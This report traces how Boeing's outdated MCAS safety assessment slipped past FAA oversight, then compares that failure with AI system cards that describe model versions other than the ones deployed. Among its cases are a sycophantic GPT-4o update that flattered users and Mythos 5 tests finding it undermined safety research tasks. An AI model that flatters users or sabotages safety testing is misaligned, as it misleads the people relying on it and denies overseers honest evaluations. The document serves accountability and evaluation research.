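The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about one employee for every 33 people in the Boeing organisation that acted on the agency's behalf. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing airliner programme, some of whom were new engineers with little certification experience. The inspector general's 2021 audit counted 47 staff in the office, only two more than the Joint Authorities Technical Review had counted.

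Boeing's procedures also made it harder for its authorised employees to raise problems. An employee who had difficulty with a certification question first had to try to resolve it within Boeing. Employees could contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give Boeing a summary of the conversation. The panel thought these steps might discourage people from sharing concerns. The inspector general also cited cases in which Boeing managers pressed for quick findings of compliance without leaving enough time for a review.

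### Would a correct assessment have changed the design?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to safer design changes. The panel thought specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and the manufacturer settle how an unusual feature will meet the rules. The FAA must close every issue paper before it certifies an aircraft. The MCAS paper would have examined the use of the stabilizer to change the feel of the control column, and the panel thought it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

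The inspector general's interviews support part of this argument. They show that some FAA staff made important decisions without knowing about the redesign.

| FAA staff | Knew of the redesign in 2016? | Role or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots | Yes | Flew the MAX in the final months of certification |
| Engineer who reviewed the safety assessment | No | Recommended delegating oversight of the system to Boeing |
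| Official who dealt with the flight manual | No | Agreed to remove MCAS from the manual |

A corrected safety assessment would have reached the engineer directly, but it might not have reached the official who dealt with the manual. That official got information from Boeing's pilots and worked in an office that handled training rather than system safety. The problem with the decision about the manual was what Boeing's staff told the official and what FAA colleagues failed to pass on. The inspector general criticised poor communication both within the FAA and between the agency and Boeing.

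There is also a strong case that correcting the figure would have changed little. Boeing reviewed the hazard after raising the limit to 2.5 degrees and still graded it major. A revised assessment would probably have listed the new limit with the same grade, based on the same assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Under that assumption, pilots would step in after only about 1.1 degrees of movement, so the higher limit would have alarmed only readers who already doubted the response time.

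The FAA's guidance gave engineers little reason to doubt its three-second allowance for a pilot's reaction, which dates back decades to a time when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. Manufacturers had to justify the time they allowed for noticing a fault only if it was shorter than one second, so they could assume one second without showing that ordinary airline pilots could notice a particular failure that quickly.

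Boeing did not revise the assessment because it still considered high speed the critical case. In 2019, the FAA also said the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency considered to be high-speed cruise. But the change also let MCAS work at the lower speeds of a climb after take-off. Both accident aircraft crashed before reaching cruise, Lion Air's 13 minutes after take-off and Ethiopian Airlines' after six.

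Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, has argued that the assessment's reasoning was wrong but that Boeing declared it openly, so the FAA could have challenged it and failed to. The evidence only partly supports him. The general rule about response times was in published FAA guidance, where any engineer could question it. But Boeing had not declared all of its assumptions about how pilots would react to MCAS, and it had sent the FAA only a summary of the hazard assessment.

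A well-informed reviewer could have objected without rejecting the FAA's guidance. Boeing's instructions for safe design told engineers to consider removing a hazard, or adding protective features and warnings, before relying on pilots to handle it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not followed this order with MCAS. It also reported a perception that Boeing wrote its hazard assessments to document designs it had already chosen. If that perception was accurate, a corrected document would have improved the design only if someone outside the design team had read it and insisted on a change.

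The interviews and documents show who lacked the information and what they decided without it, but not what they would have done with it. The panel stated its view only as a belief. The FAA test pilots' knowledge is weak evidence against that view, because flying an aircraft while MCAS works normally does not show how a crew would cope with a false sensor reading.

The closest thing to a test of whether knowing about the hazard would have changed the FAA's decisions came after the first crash. In December 2018, an FAA risk analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A month later, the agency's engineers had the full details of MCAS. The FAA still let the aircraft fly, relying on its instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on new software. Knowing about the hazard was evidently not enough to make the agency ground the aircraft.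 But an engineer who had known about it in 2016 might still have asked for a second sensor input, which would have cost far less then than grounding a fleet.

The two explanations are compatible. The assumption about pilots produced the wrong hazard grade, and the outdated assessment reduced the number of people who could have noticed. The FAA's unfinished review suggests that replacing one number would not have been enough, since the assessment was too unclear for an independent reader to follow. To give specialists a fair chance of finding the fault, Boeing would have had to explain what MCAS did, which sensor it used, how often it could act and how quickly pilots had to respond.

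### The criminal case

The criminal case concerned a narrower deception, about pilot training. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training MAX pilots needed. As a result, the group set the training using incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. The charge, conspiracy to defraud the United States, was not based on the outdated stabilizer assessment.

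The agreement came to about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which matched Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding full simulator training. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because they found that the misconduct was not widespread and senior management had not facilitated it. They also noted that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the wider scope of MCAS. The prosecutors' account of what went wrong is much narrower than the House committee's.

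Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. At his trial, an FAA official testified that Forkner had lied to her by saying MCAS would never activate in normal airline flying, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he had passed on what he knew. They also said the FAA knew about the redesign, according to their slides in Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022).

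A jury acquitted Forkner of all charges on 23 March 2022, according to an update to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The verdict did not cancel Boeing's admission, because the jury was deciding only whether prosecutors had proved Forkner guilty beyond reasonable doubt. But it leaves open how far the deception was deliberate. If Forkner's defence was accurate, the old description of MCAS had misled a senior Boeing pilot as well as the regulator.

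In May 2024, the Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal that December, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025, the department agreed to drop the charge under a new agreement. Boeing promised to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reported.

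Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He held that he had no authority to reject the government's decision, though he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Insurance Journal reported. Some of the victims' families appealed. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The court refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

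The dismissal therefore stands, and Boeing has never faced a criminal trial over the MAX. The Justice Department can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. In September 2026, payments were about to begin from a $444.5 million fund for the families of the 346 people who died (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

### Repairs to the aircraft and its safety assessment

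The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree by too much. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column. With these changes, the aircraft depends much less on how fast a pilot responds. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked to avoid.

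Boeing also had to change the safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had found that Boeing never analysed MCAS as a complete function and had reused parts of the previous 737's assessment without examining them closely enough. For the return to service, Boeing prepared an integrated safety assessment that covered MCAS, its sensors and its effects on the crew together.

An independent Technical Advisory Board reviewed this work. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and a Transportation Department research centre, and none had taken part in the original certification. The FAA later set up a similar board for Boeing's 777X, according to a library guide from Union College.

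A board of this kind could catch a late design change by comparing the final software with the final assessment, but not if it finished its review before the change, as the FAA's safety engineers in effect did with MCAS. An integrated assessment makes the comparison easier because the limit appears in one place, but someone still has to update the assessment.

### Which reforms would catch a late change

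Congress addressed this problem more directly in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, the FAA must require airliner manufacturers to submit details of any system that can operate essential flight controls without a command from the crew, including its functions, failure modes and safety assessment. Manufacturers must also disclose any later design change or new analysis that would materially alter what they submitted. They must make these disclosures to the FAA itself, even where the agency has delegated the certification work.

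If a manufacturer again quadrupled the authority of such a system a year before certification, the act would require it to tell the FAA, however it rated the hazard. The weak point is that the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change is material. A company could argue, as Boeing did in 2016, that its change did not affect the critical case. That argument would be harder to defend now, because manufacturers must submit the system's functions and failure modes.

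Two other provisions rely less on the manufacturer's judgement. The FAA must set several points during certification to check whether changes have made a system new or unusual. A check after March 2016 could have led the FAA to question the description of MCAS as a minor addition to speed trim. The FAA also cannot delegate compliance findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. This review addresses the mistaken assumption about pilots, which correcting the stabilizer limit would not have fixed.

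The inspector general's 2021 audit made 14 recommendations, including new procedures for manufacturers to notify the FAA of any change to a system safety assessment. These would help when a manufacturer revised its assessment, but Boeing changed the aircraft and failed to update the assessment. Manufacturers therefore need to notify the FAA when they change the design, as the act provides.

The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations but expected some to take almost five years. The inspector general's website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule for derivative aircraft, because the existing rule had let Boeing overlook the angle-of-attack sensor, which was unchanged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called for the rule to cover parts that can affect a changed system, in addition to parts affected by the change. The other is for the Aircraft Evaluation Group to formally document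 its approvals, so that there is a record of why it made decisions like removing MCAS from the manual.

The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety makes the methods for grading and analysing failures more consistent, and it tightens the treatment of faults that can stay hidden until a second fault occurs. An advisory group had recommended such an update in 2001. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to speed up the update and called the existing guidance "geriatric".

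The new rule alone would not catch a late change like the one to MCAS. It forbids designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, but it works only if engineers classify the failure's severity correctly. If they again classified an unwanted MCAS activation as major, they could still rely on one sensor. They could also apply the new methods perfectly to an earlier version of the software, and their conclusions might not hold for the final design.

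The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. The 2020 act gave the agency more control over this delegation, including the power to approve the individual employees Boeing selects. The FAA also told the inspector general that it was setting up an office to protect these employees from undue pressure.

In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency had taken this task back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The inspection for the certificate could in principle reveal that an alert required by the design is missing, but not that a safety assessment is outdated. The MAX aircraft that crashed had the 2.5-degree limit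 specified in their approved software requirements, so checking them against those requirements would not have exposed the outdated assessment.

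## 2019 to 2026: AI system cards and the versions they described

An inspector can check a new 737 MAX against its approved design, but no authority approves a design for an AI model, so readers of a system card depend on the developer to tell them which version it tested. OpenAI did this badly when it released o1 in December 2024. Some of the published results came from an earlier version, and readers found out from an employee's social media posts. By 2026, OpenAI was publishing dated cards for updated models and repeating most of its safety tests, though some results still came from earlier versions.

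### From model cards to system cards

Standard documents for AI models go back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted people to compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual performance scores. They also hoped the cards would help policymakers know what to ask about a model. Their two sample cards covered a smile detector and a toxic comment detector.

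*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the proposal's nine suggested sections, one of which already covered basic details such as the model's release date and version. Those details identify most of a small model that does one job, but much less of a deployed chatbot.

OpenAI used the name "system card" for documents with a wider scope, including one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card distinguished an early version of the model from the launch version. OpenAI tested its next major model, GPT-4o, for severe risks throughout development and finished with "a final sweep before model launch", according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

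OpenAI tests its models under its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for judging whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm. In 2024 the framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The worst rating in any area became the overall rating, so a borderline result for persuasion made GPT-4o medium risk overall. OpenAI would not release a model rated high until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium. Since the ratings depend on what a model can do, a developer that tests a weaker version than it releases may rate the released version too low.

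### The o1 card of December 2024

OpenAI trained o1 to reason in a long chain of thought before answering. It released a preview in September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. When the full model came out, the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that it scored worse than the preview on many of OpenAI's own tests. He suspected that OpenAI had stored the weights at too low a precision or cut the model's thinking time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, recorded the discussion in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

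An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training, rather than on the release version. The checkpoint was worse at following instructions. Roon was "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better" and advised people to try the model and mostly ignore the test results.

Another user found this hard to believe and impossible to verify, and asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card. Roon replied that progress had become so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards. Roon added that the Preparedness tests were for certifying that a model was not dangerous, and that OpenAI did not intend them as a strict measure of the model's abilities.

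Mowshowitz had already drafted a review of the card, assuming it described the released model, and had to rewrite it. On 11 December he sent OpenAI the draft and asked which results applied to the final o1. He had received no substantive reply when he published two days later.

Later that month, OpenAI posted a more precise version of the card, which names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI tested the release version for disallowed content but used the near-final one for the Preparedness tests and for outside red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI kept the earlier results because the base model had stayed the same. The later changes came from post-training, in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text, and mainly made o1 better at following instructions and formats.

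The newsletter's title is therefore an overstatement, since part of the card described the released o1. But OpenAI based o1's risk ratings on the older checkpoint. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cyberattacks and autonomy.

Better instruction-following can also make a model more capable of dangerous tasks. A model can have the knowledge a task requires and still fail a test of dangerous abilities because it misreads the task or uses a tool incorrectly. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, estimated that about 70 per cent of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious in this way. Even with those failures, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. If OpenAI's checkpoint had similar trouble, fixing it could have made the released model more capable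 of the tasks the checkpoint had failed.

OpenAI acknowledged in the o1 system card that its Preparedness results were a lower bound on the risk. thezvi objected that release decisions need an upper bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint widens the gap between the two bounds. The card was also unclear about o1 pro, a more powerful version that OpenAI released alongside o1.

None of this shows that OpenAI's own rules should have stopped the release of o1. Mowshowitz thought the model might deserve a medium rating in more areas but would have been surprised by a high one. Still, the error was in the same direction as Boeing's, because the released product was more powerful than the version that received the safety ratings. Roon's defence works only if the tested version was too far below the danger level for the improvements to close the gap, and the original explanation gave readers no way to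 judge that.

### Mismatches in 2025

Meta caused similar confusion in April 2025 when it announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena's operators thought it should have been clearer. Users noticed within days, and the downloadable version ranked much lower. The known harm is that people compared other models with one they could not download.

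In other cases the weights stayed the same and the system around them changed. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's system prompts. In July, after another change outside the model, Grok posted antisemitic messages over about 16 hours.

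In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that serve Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers. One fault sent requests to servers set up for very long inputs, and affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Users complained before Anthropic understood the cause, and the company's own tests had not detected the decline. A system card can therefore describe a model's weights correctly and still be a poor guide to the answers people get while such faults last.

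OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 so that it would respond better to people in distress. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. Users had the updated model for 24 days before OpenAI published the safety results on 27 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The delay would have mattered more if the update had made the model less safe.

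The addendum does make clear that it compares the October version of GPT-5 with a baseline, the 15 August version. Two weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which gives new baseline safety scores for the next models in the series. It refers readers to the original GPT-5 card for the safeguards, which were largely the same.

### Corrected and expanded cards in 2026

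OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and added to it the next day. According to the notice, archived by the website ConductAtlas, the addition covered safeguards for the model in the API, which can differ from those in ChatGPT.

The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a more serious correction. The table lists it in order with the other documents OpenAI published for the GPT-6 models that autumn.

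| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Card for GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 September | Clearer account of the alignment tests and their limits; revised section on how Astra reasons about being graded or monitored |
| 22 September | Corrected health results; results on updated alignment tests; appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | Appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |
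| 7 October | Update for Sol and Luna |
| 26 October | Addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 29 October | Addendum for an update to Luna |

For 19 days, the card gave wrong values for Astra on HealthBench, a test of how well a model answers health questions, because OpenAI had configured the test incorrectly. This error would have occurred even if the tested model and the released one had been identical. The log gives the date and reason for the correction but not its size, which readers could work out only from an earlier copy of the card.

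The appendix on dots covers a change to the deployed system. OpenAI had built a new product on a model it had already documented, and an always-running agent can cause harm in ways that a chatbot waiting for questions cannot. By adding to the card, OpenAI acknowledged that the results for Astra alone may not be enough.

Luna shows how quickly such documents go out of date. OpenAI first described it on 22 September, published an update on 7 October, and lists another for 29 October on its *Deployment safety* page, for a total of three descriptions in 37 days. By comparison, Boeing had almost a year between redesigning MCAS and receiving the 737 MAX's certificate.

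The October documents cover a wide range of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on disallowed requests, users under 18, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), health, mental health and factual errors. It also covers alignment, including whether the models obey restrictions and whether they deceive users when a tool breaks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a similar list and adds tests of how the model behaves when it can act as an agent.

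### Which tests OpenAI repeated in August 2026

An update two months earlier shows in detail which results OpenAI renewed and which it carried over. In July, OpenAI published a card for the GPT-5.6 family, which includes Sol, the most capable model, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On 6 August, it put new versions of both into ChatGPT to replace GPT-5.5 Instant. The coding tool Codex and the workplace product ChatGPT Work kept the July versions, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" now meant different models in different products. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the new versions, distinguishes them from the July versions by month.

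| Subject | What OpenAI tested for the August release |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content, images, users under 18, mental health, jailbreaks, health answers, factual errors | Both August versions |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) | August versions, with a published score only for Sol |
| Biological threats: help for novices | Both August versions |
| Biological threats: help for experts | August version of Sol on two tests; OpenAI skipped a third |
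| Cyberattacks | Near-final checkpoints of both models |
| AI self-improvement | No new tests |
| Filters and monitoring around the models | No new results; the July card has the details |

OpenAI gives reasons for using near-final checkpoints and for skipping tests, but not for the missing Luna scores. For cyberattacks, it had added no new training meant to improve the models' abilities between the checkpoints and the final versions. It rated both models High, which requires special safeguards and is below the top level, Critical. The case resembles that of o1, except that OpenAI stated from the start that the results came from near-final checkpoints. But the table of simulated network attacks labels its columns "August", so a reader who skipped the introduction to that part would think the scores belonged to the final models.

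For self-improvement, OpenAI relied on the July rating because Sol had performed similarly to the July version on several general tests of ability. This evidence is indirect, since those tests could miss a new skill specific to AI research.

Skipping the biology test has the strongest justification. OpenAI treats a model as Critical in this area only if it exceeds the thresholds on at least two of three tests. The August version of Sol had already fallen short on two, so a third result could not have changed the rating. That version picked out the one working protein from a set of five in 5.27 per cent of tasks, against a threshold of 30 per cent, and its DNA designs beat those of a free tool 12.55 per cent of the time, against a threshold of 90 per cent.

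But the skipped test was the one on which the July version had come closest to the threshold, scoring 0.529 against 0.600. The test measures how well a model predicts whether altered virus shells will package their contents. Under OpenAI's rule, the rating didn't require this result, but outsiders lost the measurement most likely to show whether Sol was approaching a limit. The card also gives no figures for Luna on these expert-level tests, though it concludes that neither model is Critical.

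The scores also come from particular settings. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning level, which accounts for the vast majority of use, and the capability tests at the highest. Paying users can choose how much effort Sol puts into an answer, so the published safety scores do not directly cover the higher settings. The main scores for disallowed content also exclude the filters around the model, which may make ChatGPT safer than the scores suggest. OpenAI expects this for sexual content, where it added a filter after Sol did worse than its predecessor.

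Comparing scores between cards is even harder. OpenAI usually compares a new model with the latest version of an older one, so the older model's score may differ from the one in its own card. The model may have changed, but OpenAI also revises its tests and graders, and results vary from run to run. The August card's table of health results labels the older model "GPT-5.5 Instant", without a month. Elsewhere in the card, that label appears to mean the original version, but according to a general note, comparison scores come from the latest versions. It is therefore unclear how much of Sol's 15.6-point lead on the professional version of HealthBench is an improvement over the model it replaced.

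### Do small updates leave old results valid?

Developers have good reasons to reuse earlier test results. A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and largest stage of training, so a short round of post-training is unlikely to turn a model that knows little about viruses into an expert. Capability tests are also slow, and some need specialists. If every update required the full set of tests, developers might delay changes that make a model safer, such as the October 2025 update for people in distress.

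The August card supports this for some dangerous abilities. Between the July and August versions, Sol's score fell from 7.6 to 5.27 per cent on the protein test and from 13.7 to 12.55 per cent on the DNA test. Both scores remained far below their thresholds, and the July results would have led to the same rating. Carrying results over is riskier when a score is near a threshold or when nobody has measured how far away it is. In cybersecurity, OpenAI was close to the next level, and four weeks later GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model.

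The argument is much weaker when applied to how a model behaves towards users. OpenAI published scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant on the same set of difficult requests. A score of 1 means the model never gave a disallowed answer.

| Type of request | Original version | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
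| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

By June, the original scores were badly out of date, mostly because the model had become safer. The share of requests about gore that got disallowed answers fell from about 40 to 17 per cent. But for sexual content involving minors, the share fell from 17.1 to 0.9 per cent in May and then rose to 6.1 per cent in June. OpenAI chose the test requests because earlier models handled them poorly, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

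Repeating the tests in August also revealed a problem that the old results would not have shown. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 3.3 per cent of messages from the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 9.9 per cent for the August version of Sol, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI released Sol anyway because it had seen no such increase in trials with real users, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The card includes the unfavourable result, so readers can dispute that decision.

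The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder test of the developers' argument. On 25 April, OpenAI changed the model in ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect people's mental health and encourage them to take risks. The updated model was still called GPT-4o, and its card dated from the previous year.

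A modest update had therefore changed the model's behaviour enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update. This refutes the broad claim that small post-training changes leave safety results valid, but not the narrower claim that they leave results on dangerous abilities valid. The Preparedness tests in the GPT-4o card covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Flattering users does not help anyone build a weapon, so repeating those tests would probably have produced the same medium rating.

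Repeating old tests would not have prevented the episode either, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Before the release, the update's results on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Boeing's simulator trials had a similar weakness, since they moved the stabilizer without reproducing the false warnings that a faulty sensor would also have caused.

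OpenAI's later tests come closer to this kind of problem. The August 2026 card includes conversations about emotional reliance in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the conversation can develop in different directions. OpenAI grades every answer in these conversations, but only the last one in its standard tests.

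## 2023 to 2026: what outsiders can detect

After the first 737 MAX crash, the flight recorder showed how far the stabilizer had moved, but almost nobody outside Boeing and the FAA had the safety assessment to compare it with. With AI systems the problem is reversed, because anyone can read the system card but outsiders can't inspect the system they use. They can study what the provider publishes about its versions, or query the system and look for changes in its answers.

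### Tracing an answer back to a safety test

Abraham and Bucknall developed the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how well a company's public documents connect its safety tests to the models it serves. Its 29 questions include whether customers can pin an exact version and whether a safety report names the version tested. They applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also put four separate questions to seven hosts, such as Together AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which run other developers' models for customers.

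The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Cohere, which has no chatbot to assess, got 22 of the 35 points available to it, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's.

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model identifiers | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
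| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |

Changelogs have a similar weakness. Eight developers keep a changelog, but only three or four (the study gives both figures) use it to describe changes in how an existing model behaves. Two developers flag changes that affect safety.

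Abraham and Bucknall tested the chain of custody by checking whether each developer's latest safety document gave a unique identifier for the tested model, whether the API still offered that model, and whether the document described the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. They found no complete chain at any of the nine companies.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't state which snapshot produced the results, so a customer who pins one cannot tell whether the scores apply to it.

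Anthropic came closest, stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. But some of the card's scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to look for an upper bound on risk, though those scores may not describe the model customers use.

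Even if a system card named the snapshot behind every score, outsiders would have no public way to confirm that the deployed weights, system prompt and filters match those in the evaluation. An API response includes a model name, but that name comes from the provider. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven developers with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot runs.

The choice of host adds further differences. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days. Numerical precision can affect a model's answers, and Together AI was the only host to disclose the precision at which it ran each model. Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes if the files do. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same version later. Hosts can therefore publish more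 precise identifiers, although customers still have to trust that the host runs the version it names.

The scorecard has several limits. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence without rescoring the companies, so there is no estimate of how much two raters would disagree. The scorecard covers only public evidence, and Abraham and Bucknall warn that a low score is not proof of misconduct. Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study, which limited what they could check. The totals also include points for practices that have no bearing on whether a company's card matches its product, such as giving customers long notice before retiring a model.

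The zeros are more reliable than the ranking because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and technical references for a counterexample whenever all nine developers scored zero on a question.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also found that none of the 13 providers it examined, seven developers and six hosts, had public documents that completed the chain of custody. Both studies searched the same kind of documents for the same kind of link, so their agreement is weaker support than a matching result from a different method would be.

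The ICML study also ran four small experiments on deployed models:

- The first examined answers that steered the user away from a risky request without refusing it. A test that counted only outright refusals would miss these.
- The second compared different services offering DeepSeek V3.
- The third compared languages within a single deployment.
- The fourth repeated queries over 30 days, with settings meant to remove random variation.

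Behaviour varied by type of response, service, language and time. The study could not identify the causes, because no public record linked the systems to particular tested versions.

### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Knowing which version a developer tested is of limited use if nobody else can repeat the test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses the documents but does not test the models.

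Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal test software or on very large amounts of computing power, and others on configurations that the public API did not offer. OpenAI and Google had similar practices. Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with others and about contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data.

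For a time, outsiders could not query the two models because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive. They were still offline when Simula published its analysis.

Simula also criticised how the card presented bad news. The card reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Its defences against prompt injection had also weakened. Simula thought the card gave these results too little prominence under a reassuring headline, and it saw a comparable pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. How prominent a result should be is partly a matter of judgement, and a careful reader could find these in the card, but an outsider who relied on the headline would have missed them.

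Another complaint was about a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling users. According to the change log in the *Claude Fable 5* card, Anthropic later revised its safeguards for work on developing advanced language models. These safeguards now switch to one of its Opus models instead. Either method can mislead an outside tester who does not know that the safeguard is active, because the tester would be measuring a deliberately weakened model under the original method and a different model under the new one.

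### How many queries it takes to show a change

Outsiders can also test the live system. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved in March and June of that year. They found substantial changes in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). Their study gave later researchers a reason to monitor commercial models continuously.

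Such comparisons are harder than they look because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a small change in its refusal rate may be due to chance. The following example uses a hypothetical model.

Suppose a tester sends a random sample of borderline requests in March and another in June, and the refusal rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two rates would typically vary by chance. With n queries in each period, it is:

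√(0.10 × 0.90 / n + 0.14 × 0.86 / n)

| Queries in each period | Standard error | Observed difference in standard errors | Chance of a difference this large with no real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 percentage points | 1.2 | About 22% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 percentage points | 2.8 | About 0.6% |

With 200 queries per period, the tester has little reason to believe that anything changed, but with 1,000, chance is an unlikely explanation. Even 1,000 queries would not always be enough. If the true rates were 10 and 14 per cent, a test with the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms would detect the change about 79 per cent of the time with 1,000 queries per period and about 23 per cent of the time with 200.

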